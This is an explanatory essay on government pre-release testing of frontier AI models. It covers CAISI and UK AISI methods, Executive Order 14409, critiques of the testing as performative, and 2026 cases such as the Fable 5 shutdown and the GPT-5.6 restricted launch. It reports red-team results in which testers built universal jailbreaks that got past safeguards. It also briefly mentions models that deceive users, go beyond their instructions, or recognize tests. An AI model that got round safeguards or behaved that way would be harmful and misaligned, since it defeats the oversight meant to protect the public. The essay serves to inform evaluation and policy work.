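# Government testing of AI models before release: the case that it is symbolic, and what would make it effective

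## How do governments test AI models before release?

Pre-deployment testing checks an AI model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before its developer releases it to the public. Governments focus on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that roughly match or exceed the most capable in existence. Such a model can answer questions, write software and, with access to other programs, carry out long tasks on a computer by itself. Its developer does not build it for one task and cannot tell from the design everything it will be able to do, so someone has to test it to find out.

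In the United States, a small center in the Commerce Department tests AI models before release. The Trump administration renamed it from the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is still its most familiar name. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute), according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Both test models by agreement with the developers.

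### What testers measure

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as find and exploit a software flaw. UK AISI looks for abilities that would help someone misuse a model for cyber, chemical or biological attacks, and for the ability to act autonomously. Most of these skills also have legitimate uses. For example, a model that finds software flaws helps people who repair them as well as attackers, so a high score shows potential for harm but does not show how much harm will follow.

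Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Testers measure their strength by attacking them, usually with jailbreaks, which are inputs worded so that the model answers a request it would normally refuse. These tests need the version of the model that the public will get. A capability evaluation, such as a test of whether a model could help build a weapon, reveals little if the model refuses to answer, so developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed.

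Testers can also study how a model behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it. It might, for example, deceive its user or go beyond its instructions to finish a job. Strong defenses against malicious users do not rule out such behavior, because it comes from the model itself. Developers do some of this work themselves. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, included research on monitoring a model's written reasoning for deception in its safety report on o1, a model it released in December 2024.

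### One test from start to finish

In the autumn of 2024, CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The procedure is still worth studying closely because the two institutes described it at length in a technical report, published under their names at the time, US AISI and UK AISI (2024). The model itself is long obsolete, and its scores don't show what AI can do now.

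Anthropic gave both institutes access for a limited period before the release on October 22, 2024. Each ran its own tests, and they consulted each other on methods and on what the results meant. The tests covered biology, cyber, software and AI development, and the strength of safeguards. The institutes also compared the model with others already available, including its predecessor and OpenAI's GPT-4o. If a new model is no better at hacking than one that has been publicly available for months, releasing it probably adds little to the risk of hacking.

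Staff first ran early versions of the tests on practice tasks and read the results by hand, looking for problems unrelated to the model's ability that held it back. CAISI's biology testers saw that the model made formatting errors in its commands, so they adjusted the tools. After fixing the prompts and software, staff ran the full set of tests, reviewed the results and wrote up their findings. They still found a few bugs. In some cyber tasks, the model had submitted the right answer in the wrong format because the prompt was ambiguous, and UK AISI counted those answers as correct. Testers call this work elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability with good prompts, tools, time and computing power. Without it, a capable model can look harmless because of small formatting errors, such as a misplaced quotation mark.

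For many of the tasks the model worked as an agent, in a loop:

1. The testers' software sent it a description of the task, a list of available tools and a record of every step so far.
2. The model wrote out some reasoning and proposed an action.
3. The software carried out the action on a sealed-off virtual computer and added the result to the record, and the loop began again.

It ended when the model solved the task or ran out of steps.

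UK AISI's cyber tests used 47 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the agent must break into a system and find a hidden string of characters. Outside experts and staff had written 32 of them privately, partly to keep the solutions out of the model's training data, and reviewers had rated each one by the skill a human would need. The testers counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. The model solved 90% of the challenges at the level of a technical person with no security background, and 36% at the level of an apprentice with one to three years in the field. The best comparison model solved 82% and 29%.

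These percentages are less decisive than they look. The apprentice level had fourteen tasks, so 36% against 29% means five tasks solved against four. The institutes calculated their margin of error by dividing the standard deviation of the task scores by the square root of the number of tasks. For the 36% figure, that gives about 13 percentage points, nearly twice the gap between the two models. In CAISI's own cyber test of 40 challenges from public competitions, the new model instead trailed by one task, solving thirteen (32.5%) to the best comparison model's fourteen (35%).

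A person who misuses a model will often work alongside it, and fully automatic tests miss that. UK AISI therefore had an expert help the model with some challenges it had failed, by adding hints to the prompt or correcting its steps as it worked. UK AISI wanted to find out how little human help the model needed to succeed.

In biology, CAISI gave the model multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research and compared its answers with those the test's makers had collected from human experts. The model did worse than the experts on most of the question sets. It slightly outscored them on questions about DNA and protein sequences, but only when given a programming tool for handling genetic data. UK AISI also ran biological tests but did not publish the findings. On software and AI development, CAISI had the model try to improve other AI programs, scoring it from 0% for no improvement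 to 100% for the best that humans had achieved. NIST's shorter public summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, reports that the model averaged 57%, against 48% for the best comparison model.

The safeguard tests gave the clearest results of the exercise. UK AISI tested the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a question-and-answer jailbreak it had written for the previous version and left unchanged. On a public set of harmful requests, the model complied 78% of the time on the first attempt, and with 98% of the requests in at least one of five attempts. A simple template aimed at agents raised its compliance with malicious multi-step tasks from 13% to 84%. The question-and-answer jailbreak did not noticeably reduce the model's accuracy on difficult science questions, which was 60.6% without the attack and 60.1% with it. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards would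 not reliably stop a determined person, and noted that earlier research had found the same of other companies' models.

Both institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release. The report came out on November 19, four weeks after the model. In a disclaimer near the front, US AISI and UK AISI told readers not to treat the results as an indication of whether the model was safe or appropriate to release. They had examined a few domains, for a short time and at a cost well below that of paying humans to do the same tasks, and they expected real users to discover better techniques and more thorough ways around the safeguards. They left Anthropic to decide what the results implied for the release.

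The institutes ran a second joint test that December, on OpenAI's o1. Their technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) covered biology, cyber, and software and AI development, but had no section on safeguards. They again shared initial findings with the developer before release. Neither joint test included the model's own tendencies as a domain.

### From a summit pledge to five US agreements

Government testing of this kind dates from the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. On the second day, leaders of ten countries and the European Union met executives from ten companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement, records that governments recognized an "increasing role" in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models before and after deployment for dangers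 to national security, public safety and society. They planned to build their own testing capacity and to share results where it was safe. Britain launched its institute as its contribution. In a press release, the UK government presented this as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for judging whether their models were safe. But the chair's statement includes no timetable for companies to hand over models and no consequence for a bad result.

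Companies followed through unevenly on pre-release testing. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) reports that by June 2024, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had shared models with the UK AISI before launch. OpenAI had shared models after launch, but it was unclear whether it had shared any beforehand.

The United States made its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on August 29, 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company's memorandum of understanding provided that CAISI was to receive major new models before and after public release and was to suggest safety improvements, working closely with UK AISI. The test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet came within two months. The full texts were not public, and Haven pointed out that the announcement left open which findings would call for action and what would happen if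 a company ignored one.

CAISI was created as a result of a 2023 executive order by President Biden, which President Trump rescinded on the day he took office in January 2025. Many expected the center to turn from safety to speeding up AI. But Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that it kept testing models and published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In the spring of 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive, the White House began to rethink its hands-off approach after Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos, was too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding serious software flaws.

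On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in force on renegotiated terms, bringing the total to five developers. Meta and Amazon, which had both sent leaders to the Bletchley session, had no such agreements. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other parts of the government can take part through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. This is the most quoted figure about CAISI, but it may include tests done after release, since the preceding sentence in the announcement mentions assessments both before and after deployment.

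The companies' names don't show what CAISI would test their models for. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, wrote that capability assessments are "only as good as the threat models behind them" and that CAISI would need to define and publish its threat models, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Four weeks later, on June 2, 2026, Trump added a second arrangement led by other agencies when he signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order is mostly about defending government networks and critical infrastructure against hackers who use AI, but Section 3 covers models before release. Trump assigned that work to the Treasury, the Department of War acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Department of Homeland Security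 acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, and gave them 60 days. They had to consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI.

Clause (a) requires the agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, the director of CISA and others from the Department of War. The Commerce Department is not on this shorter list. Only cyber ability counts, so a model that could help someone grow a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model.

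Under clause (b), the agencies must also design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could ask the government whether a model in development meets the definition. It could also give the government access to a covered model, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, "for a period of up to 30 days" before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer could work with the government to choose those partners, who would get the model early to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration finalized the framework in August 2026 but had still not published it in mid-October.

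The 30 days in the order run up to a model's release to partners, not its release to the public. Many summaries get this wrong. The summary line of CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, for example, describes the order as asking companies to share previews with the government before public release, and doesn't mention the partners. If a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and utilities on June 30 and to everybody else in September, the government's window opens on May 31 at the earliest and closes on June 30. Section 3 sets no minimum for the government's access and no interval between the partner release and the public one, which could follow a day or six months later. The partner release is a logical cutoff because it is when the model first reaches users outside the company and the government. But the 30 days may be over well before the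 developer has settled on the version, and the safeguards, that the public will get.

Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit requirement for new AI models, including frontier models. A developer that declines to take part breaks no rule in the section, and the section gives the government no power to hold back the release of a model that performs badly. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an explainer for members of Congress, warned that coverage could have gaps if major developers stay out or the criteria for covered models are narrow, and that the review could be too short to find the risks.

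## What would make a test performative or short-sighted?

The day after Trump signed the order, Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) reported that critics thought the order might be short-sighted. They also thought it offered only "performative" reassurance, because it changed very little about how and when developers release models. These two complaints are often made together, but they call for different remedies.

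A test is performative if no result would change what happens to the model. Even a scientifically sound test that finds every dangerous ability a model has is performative if the developer would release the model regardless. A test is short-sighted if its result may affect the release but it misses dangers that arise earlier, later or outside its subject. For example, a bad score on a cyber test might stop a release, but the model's main danger could lie in biology, or thieves could have copied the model a month before the test began. Giving the testers a veto would fix the first problem but not the second.

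A test can change what happens to a model without blocking its release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual release, restricted access and hosted access (in which customers use a model on someone else's computers) among the ways to release a model. If a developer responds to a bad result by strengthening the safeguards, or by selling only to vetted customers for a few months, the test was not performative, because it changed the developer's decision.

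### Review without consequence

Emma Hatheway, who studies technology policy at Columbia University, made the charge of performative testing in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026). She was writing a month before the order, when the New York Times had just reported on the plans for it. Under one option, the NSA and other agencies would review new models without necessarily blocking any. Hatheway replied that "reviewing a model without consequence does not equate with meaningful oversight". She allowed that CAISI's security evaluations might be rigorous, but objected that a review that cannot block a release leaves the decision to the company's executives. Anthropic's executives chose to hold back Mythos, and other executives with the same evidence could have chosen to release it.

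Even a government with the power to block a release may run performative tests. *Oversight of AI* (2023), a summary by the law firm Gibson Dunn, describes a US Senate subcommittee hearing on May 16, 2023, that covered a possible new AI agency and a licensing scheme. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, told The Verge that she distrusted the licensing idea and expected "some sort of superficial checkbox exercise", in which companies would get their license and carry on as usual without facing real liability when their systems went wrong. If the requirements are so easy that every company meets them, the agency will never use its legal power to refuse a license, and its review will be as performative as one with no legal force.

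Outsiders can't easily tell whether a test is performative, because that depends on what would have happened if the results had been different. In 2024, CAISI and UK AISI gave Anthropic and OpenAI their initial findings before the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and both models came out. The same thing would have happened if the companies were ready to stop a dangerous model and these were acceptable, or if they had never meant to act on the findings.

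One remedy is for the government and the developer to commit, before a test, to what they will do about its results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed standard for reporting evaluations, asks evaluators to state which results would trigger which actions, such as releasing the model, withholding it, redesigning it or monitoring it more closely. Anyone who could read such a commitment would know whether a bad result was supposed to lead to action. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* says only the participating companies know the details of the framework set up under the order, so outsiders cannot check this.

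### Dangers outside the window

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) remains the most direct argument that testing before release is short-sighted. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compared such testing with crash tests for cars. A crash test can wait until shortly before a car goes on sale, because the car endangers few people until somebody drives it. But a powerful AI model can do harm while it is still inside the company. Thieves may steal it, employees may misuse it, and it may pursue unintended goals while the company uses it for its own research. The company can end the last two risks by no longer using the model, but a finished model is worth stealing even if it sits idle.

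In its footnotes, METR called testing before release probably necessary, though insufficient, and accepted that it could prevent many harms by outside users. It also wanted companies to test earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use.

Other dangers appear after release. *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, contains separate assessments by Ferren and Vinh Nguyen. Nguyen pointed out that a model may look unremarkable when tested alone but become a powerful hacking tool once somebody connects it to other software and real networks. He also warned that if government evaluators cannot keep pace with developers, they will assess "yesterday's models against yesterday's threats".

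A test result can also become outdated while the model's name stays the same. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, followed an AI agent that conducts job interviews, using 2,611 recordings scored by human reviewers. The agent's reliability shifted noticeably even between the company's logged updates. After about five weeks without a new evaluation, the uncertainty about its reliability had grown as large as the biggest change they had seen from an update. They call the five-week figure imprecise, and it provides little evidence of how fast a result on bioweapons would become outdated. But developers also alter frontier models and their safeguards after release. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, therefore favor continuing evaluation with a basis in law over one-off tests.

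A test can also be called performative or short-sighted because of what it examines or where it fits in the wider system of oversight. In *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight* (2026), for example, Data & Society objected to relying on "a single point of intervention" in a laboratory.

### What a test can do without a veto

Defenders of voluntary testing reply that developers can use test results to repair a model, not only to decide whether to stop its release. *From More to Better* (2026), a paper on how companies evaluate AI products, distinguishes tests that help engineers find and fix weaknesses from tests that guard against rare, damaging failures and may justify blocking a launch. According to Cybersecurity Dive, NIST said one purpose of the May 2026 agreements was to encourage "voluntary product improvements". UK AISI has no veto, yet Transformer's *Making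 CAISI the AI agency we need* credits it with routinely finding vulnerabilities that other government agencies overlook.

In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) propose a way for a test to help defenders even if the developer changes nothing and the government has no power over the release. They point out that developers know what their models can do weeks or months before the organizations that will have to defend against them do. Under their proposal, a developer would let CAISI test a model two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI found that the model threatened critical infrastructure or local governments, it would tell CISA, whose director would judge whether a specific significant incident was likely to occur imminently. If so, the director could draw on an existing federal fund to help likely victims find their weak points and hunt for intruders.

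A warning of this kind doesn't change the model, so a test that produced nothing else would still, strictly speaking, be performative. It could still be well worth running, but its value depends on what defenders can do in a few weeks. Ferren, a fellow at the same think tank as Nguyen, doubts they can do much. He writes that finding vulnerabilities is often the easy part. Many school districts and water plants struggle to install the fixes, and the federal government has cut the cybersecurity staff who might help them. Other developers may also soon match the model's abilities without giving anyone a head start.

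The third reply is that voluntary testing helps prepare for a law. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, considers the order a basis for a workable system of regulation, but faults it for not making that system mandatory. But the same testing may make a law less likely. Ball and Frazier recommend it to developers because they think a voluntary framework is the best way to keep a mandatory one "off the table". Experience with testing would help legislators write a good law, but it would also help companies argue that no law is needed.

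### What a test is worth: a worked example

The numbers below are invented to illustrate the effect of each of these failings, and do not estimate the danger of any real model.

Suppose a new model has a 4% chance of being dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model does 100 units of harm, and releasing a safe one does none. Holding back either kind loses 5 units of benefit. Without a test, releasing the model has an expected loss of 0.04 × 100 = 4 units and holding it back has a loss of 5, so releasing it is the better choice.

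Out of 1,000 such models, 40 are dangerous and 960 are safe. A test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones would flag 32 dangerous models and 96 safe ones, 128 in all. If developers hold every flagged model and release the rest, the eight dangerous models the test missed do 800 units of harm, and the 128 holds add 640 units of loss. The total is 1,440, so the test reduces the expected loss per model from 4 to 1.44, a gain of 2.56. The table gives the same calculation for a test that goes wrong in various ways.

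| Case | Harm per 1,000 models | Cost of holds per 1,000 models | Loss per model | Gain per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 40 × 100 = 4,000 | 0 | 4.00 | – |
| Test catches 80% and developers act on it | 8 × 100 = 800 | 128 × 5 = 640 | 1.44 | 2.56 |
| Same test, but developers release regardless | 40 × 100 = 4,000 | 0 | 4.00 | 0 |
| Test catches only 20% | 32 × 100 = 3,200 | 104 × 5 = 520 | 3.72 | 0.28 |
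| Test catches 80%, but half the harm comes before the results | 8 × 100 + 32 × 50 = 2,400 | 128 × 5 = 640 | 3.04 | 0.96 |

If developers will release a model whatever the test finds, the test is performative and has no benefit to offset its cost. Zhang and Esposito proved a general version of this for a company that evaluates its own AI agent. If the company cannot repair what an evaluation reveals, or has fixed its repair schedule in advance, the evaluation achieves nothing and the company loses the money it spent on it. A release date that nobody will move has the same effect.

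A developer may have a financial reason to release a model that has just failed a test. Of the 128 flagged models, 32 are dangerous, so a flagged model has a 25% chance of being dangerous, and releasing it brings an expected harm of 25. Holding it costs only 5, but the developer may bear that whole cost while most of the harm falls on strangers. If the developer expects to pay for less than a fifth of the harm, releasing the model is cheaper for it. West's complaint about liability matters because a company that must pay for the damage has its own reason to heed a warning.

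The example also quantifies the industry's objection. Of the 128 holds, 96 (75%) fall on safe models. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, predicted that mandatory vetting would do little for security while significantly harming innovation and competition. When safe models outnumber dangerous ones by 24 to one, even careful testers with a modest error rate will raise more false alarms than true ones. The holds are still worthwhile in this example, since every four cost 20 units and prevent 100 units of harm, but they would not be if each cost more than 25 units. The objection therefore depends heavily on how much a delay costs, and a three-week pause to repair safeguards costs far less than a ban.

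To apply the same arithmetic to the defenders' reply, suppose developers release every model regardless, but early warnings let defenders prevent a quarter of the harm from the 32 dangerous models that the test caught. That saves 32 × 25 = 800 units, or 0.8 per model, before subtracting the cost of responding to 128 warnings. This is less than a third of what the test achieves when developers act on it, but much better than nothing.

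### Six conditions for a useful test

The table shows how a test loses its value, and from that one can work out what a useful test needs:

1. Competence: the testers have the skill, staff and money to find a danger that is there.
2. Access: they get the versions of the model, and the information about it, that the search requires.
3. Validity: the result reflects what the model would do in real use.
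4. Timing: the result arrives while acting on it can still prevent most of the harm.
5. Independence: the findings do not depend on what the developer or the government would like to hear.
6. Authority: a bad result changes the release, even when that is expensive for the developer.

The testers' competence and their access to the model largely determine whether a test catches 80% of dangerous models or 20%. In AI Now Institute's *Big Tech Moves Fast, DC Doesn't*, West doubted the competence of outside auditors, calling it "a fairly weak foundation" to have under-resourced third parties police technology giants. Even skilled testers need a version of the model that will answer their questions.

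A test lacks validity if its laboratory results don't hold in use. It may catch 80% of the dangerous models in a laboratory but far fewer of those that would cause trouble outside it. Carroll (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, found that most evaluations reveal little about how often a model will misbehave in use, because they cover too few situations, do not resemble ordinary use and are recognizable as tests. Such evaluations still have value, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that the useful question is which claims a given evaluation can establish. For example, UK AISI proved that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards could be broken when it broke through them, but a failed attempt would not have proved that nobody could.

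Test results are more open to pressure when the tester depends on the developer. Outside testers get unreleased models only because companies volunteer them, so they must stay on the companies' "good side", according to a source in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still rest on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. Developers don't hire a government tester, but under a voluntary agreement it still relies on them to submit their next models. If that leads it to soften one in four bad findings, a test that catches 80% of dangerous models in effect catches 60%.

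Authority can come from a law, a developer's binding promise or the threat of liability. Critics of performative testing ask for this condition most, but it is dangerous to grant without the others. If the test that catches only 20% of dangerous models also produced its results after half the harm had occurred, acting on them would prevent 8 × 50 = 400 units of harm per 1,000 models, but the holds would cause 520. A government that enforced the results would therefore do more damage than one that ignored them.

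## Has government testing changed any release?

In June 2026 the US government changed the release of two new families of AI models. An order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5, three days after launch. Two weeks later, at the White House's request, OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 from the general public for thirteen days. UK AISI has also found weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards, which the company then tried to fix.

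It is harder to say how much of this was due to testing. Officials can act on a tip from another company, or for political reasons, as easily as on a test result. Testing changed a release only if the release would have gone differently without the test's findings.

### Flaws that OpenAI patched

The least disputed effect of government testing is on safeguards. Developers report outside testers' findings in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. For GPT-5.5, the predecessor of GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave both institutes a version representative of the planned release and another that refused fewer cyber requests. CAISI tested the model's abilities in biology and cyber. OpenAI says CAISI's cyber specialists saw a marginal improvement over an older model, GPT-5.3-Codex.

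UK AISI also attacked the safeguards. In six hours, its experts built a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats the safeguards across many forbidden requests. It worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in longer exchanges where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not confirm that the final ones worked because the version it received had a configuration fault. OpenAI launched the model without that confirmation. It reported that the launch version blocked every verified, serious cyber jailbreak from its other outside testers, but it could not report the same about UK AISI's.

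UK AISI and OpenAI went through several rounds of testing on GPT-5.6, in which UK AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI tried to close them. OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. These jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact, and some let it work through long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them. By the public launch on July 9, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks UK AISI had reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

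UK AISI's attackers had advantages that a criminal would lack. They could read the reasoning of the AI system that monitors conversations, knew the exact wording of its policy, and saw immediately how it had labeled each attempt. An outsider would probably need longer to find a jailbreak. But fixing one jailbreak may do little against the next, and OpenAI gives no figures for how well these fixes worked.

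OpenAI does give figures for a jailbreak that it found through its own automated search and measured on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the attacker's success rate was 10% at first and 0% after the repairs. The same comparison for the vulnerabilities UK AISI found would show whether OpenAI had fixed those too.

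Four private firms were attacking the GPT-5.6 safeguards over the same weeks, so OpenAI might have learned of some of these flaws without a government tester. But UK AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks over successive rounds, which suggests that the other testers had not led OpenAI to close them. These repairs are good evidence that government testing can improve a product, but weaker evidence that it can hold one back, since OpenAI does not describe either set of findings as a reason to postpone a launch.

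### Anthropic's own decision on Mythos Preview

A developer, Anthropic, imposed the first big restriction of 2026. In April, it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, through Project Glasswing. When it launched Fable 5 in June, the company recalled saying in April that it hoped to offer all its users the same level of ability once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse.

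A month after Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos, UK AISI published test results for a newer version of the model. It had tested this version on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that the model completed a range called The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. UK AISI estimated that this 32-step attack on a corporate network would take an expert 20 hours. The model also completed Cooling Tower, a range no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts.

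These results supported Anthropic's decision, but they came too late to cause it. UK AISI had also tested an earlier version, and those findings could have influenced the decision in April. Anthropic explained the decision by saying that models of this class had come to pose significant risks.

Here the influence ran mostly from the company to the government. Treasury Secretary Bessent's concerns about what Mythos could do to the financial sector helped reopen talks between the White House and Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Trump did not sign the executive order on testing until June, so the government would have had no such framework in place if Anthropic had decided in April to sell Mythos Preview to everyone.

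### Fable 5: nineteen days offline

On June 9 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to everyone, with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests. When a classifier flagged a request about hacking, or almost anything in biology and chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's early data.

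Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the US government, UK AISI, private organizations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards in the weeks before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, although Anthropic disclosed on launch day that UK AISI had made progress toward one in a brief first round of testing.

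The American testers' pre-launch conclusions are not public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models has four sections on UK AISI's work, covering cyber ability, safeguard strength, the model's conduct and how well its reasoning can be monitored. CAISI does not appear in any section heading.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the Commerce Department. Export controls limit which foreign countries or people may receive a technology. The directive barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. It reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

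The directive gave no specifics about the danger. It followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon had raised its concerns with Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, signed the letter.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much the finding mattered. The Amazon researchers' prompts had led Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company tried the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

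If that is right, Fable 5 gave attackers nothing that was not already available. CAISI and UK AISI had used the same kind of comparison in 2024, when they measured Claude 3.5 Sonnet against models already on the market. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter.

To explain how the technique got through, Anthropic says it had tuned its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that anything dangerous would lie well inside the blocked area. It calls the outer band of this area a safety margin. A jailbreak that reaches only into the margin gets an answer that the classifier should have stopped but that helps an attacker very little. According to Anthropic, every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported up to June 30 was of this kind.

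The government has not published its reasoning, but one can make a case for the order. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, and only the safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release. On June 12 Anthropic described the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Such a request takes no skill, and officials might reasonably have feared that many more would follow.

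Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they work for, how easy they are to use, and how easy they are to obtain. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparison holds, but it might score higher on ease of use. There was no agreed scale in June, so neither side could cite a threshold that Fable 5 had or hadn't crossed.

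Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. CAISI then tested the original and improved safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, nineteen days after the order.

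Lutnick set out the terms in a letter. Anthropic had agreed to look proactively for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 would go only to approved US organizations. Lutnick also wrote on X that the government had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

Researchers at a private company triggered this shutdown with work they did after the launch. The government's pre-release tests had not prevented the launch, and no one has shown that those tests found the same flaw. Government testing may have helped end the shutdown, since CAISI examined the new classifier before the Commerce Department lifted the controls.

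Anthropic says CAISI found that Fable 5's original safeguards were already extraordinarily strong. If so, the test results gave little support for the order to take the model offline. Either the officials who issued the order held Fable 5 to a stricter standard than CAISI did, or they wanted something from Anthropic besides a better classifier.

### GPT-5.6: a limited launch at the government's request

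Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 after the company had been previewing the model with the government for about a month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate. Lutnick also wanted all relevant parts of the government to have tested and approved the model.

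On June 26 OpenAI therefore opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each company and that OpenAI had not expected such severe limits. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says more mildly that the company had "shared" its partners' participation with the government. OpenAI also objected to this kind of process becoming the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others. Sam Altman, its chief executive, posted that OpenAI had been planning an open launch.

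UK AISI's published results lend some support to the comparison with Mythos. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three versions, completed The Last Ones in seven of ten attempts, against six of ten for the newer Mythos Preview. That difference is too small to be meaningful with only ten attempts each, but both did far better than GPT-5.5, which succeeded twice. UK AISI judged that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security if it was given access and directed to attack, but noted that its simulated networks were smaller and simpler than real ones.

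OpenAI judged Sol below the "Critical" level in its own risk framework. A model at that level could, for instance, carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general instruction. In tests on widely used, hardened software, Sol found real bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not assemble a complete one.

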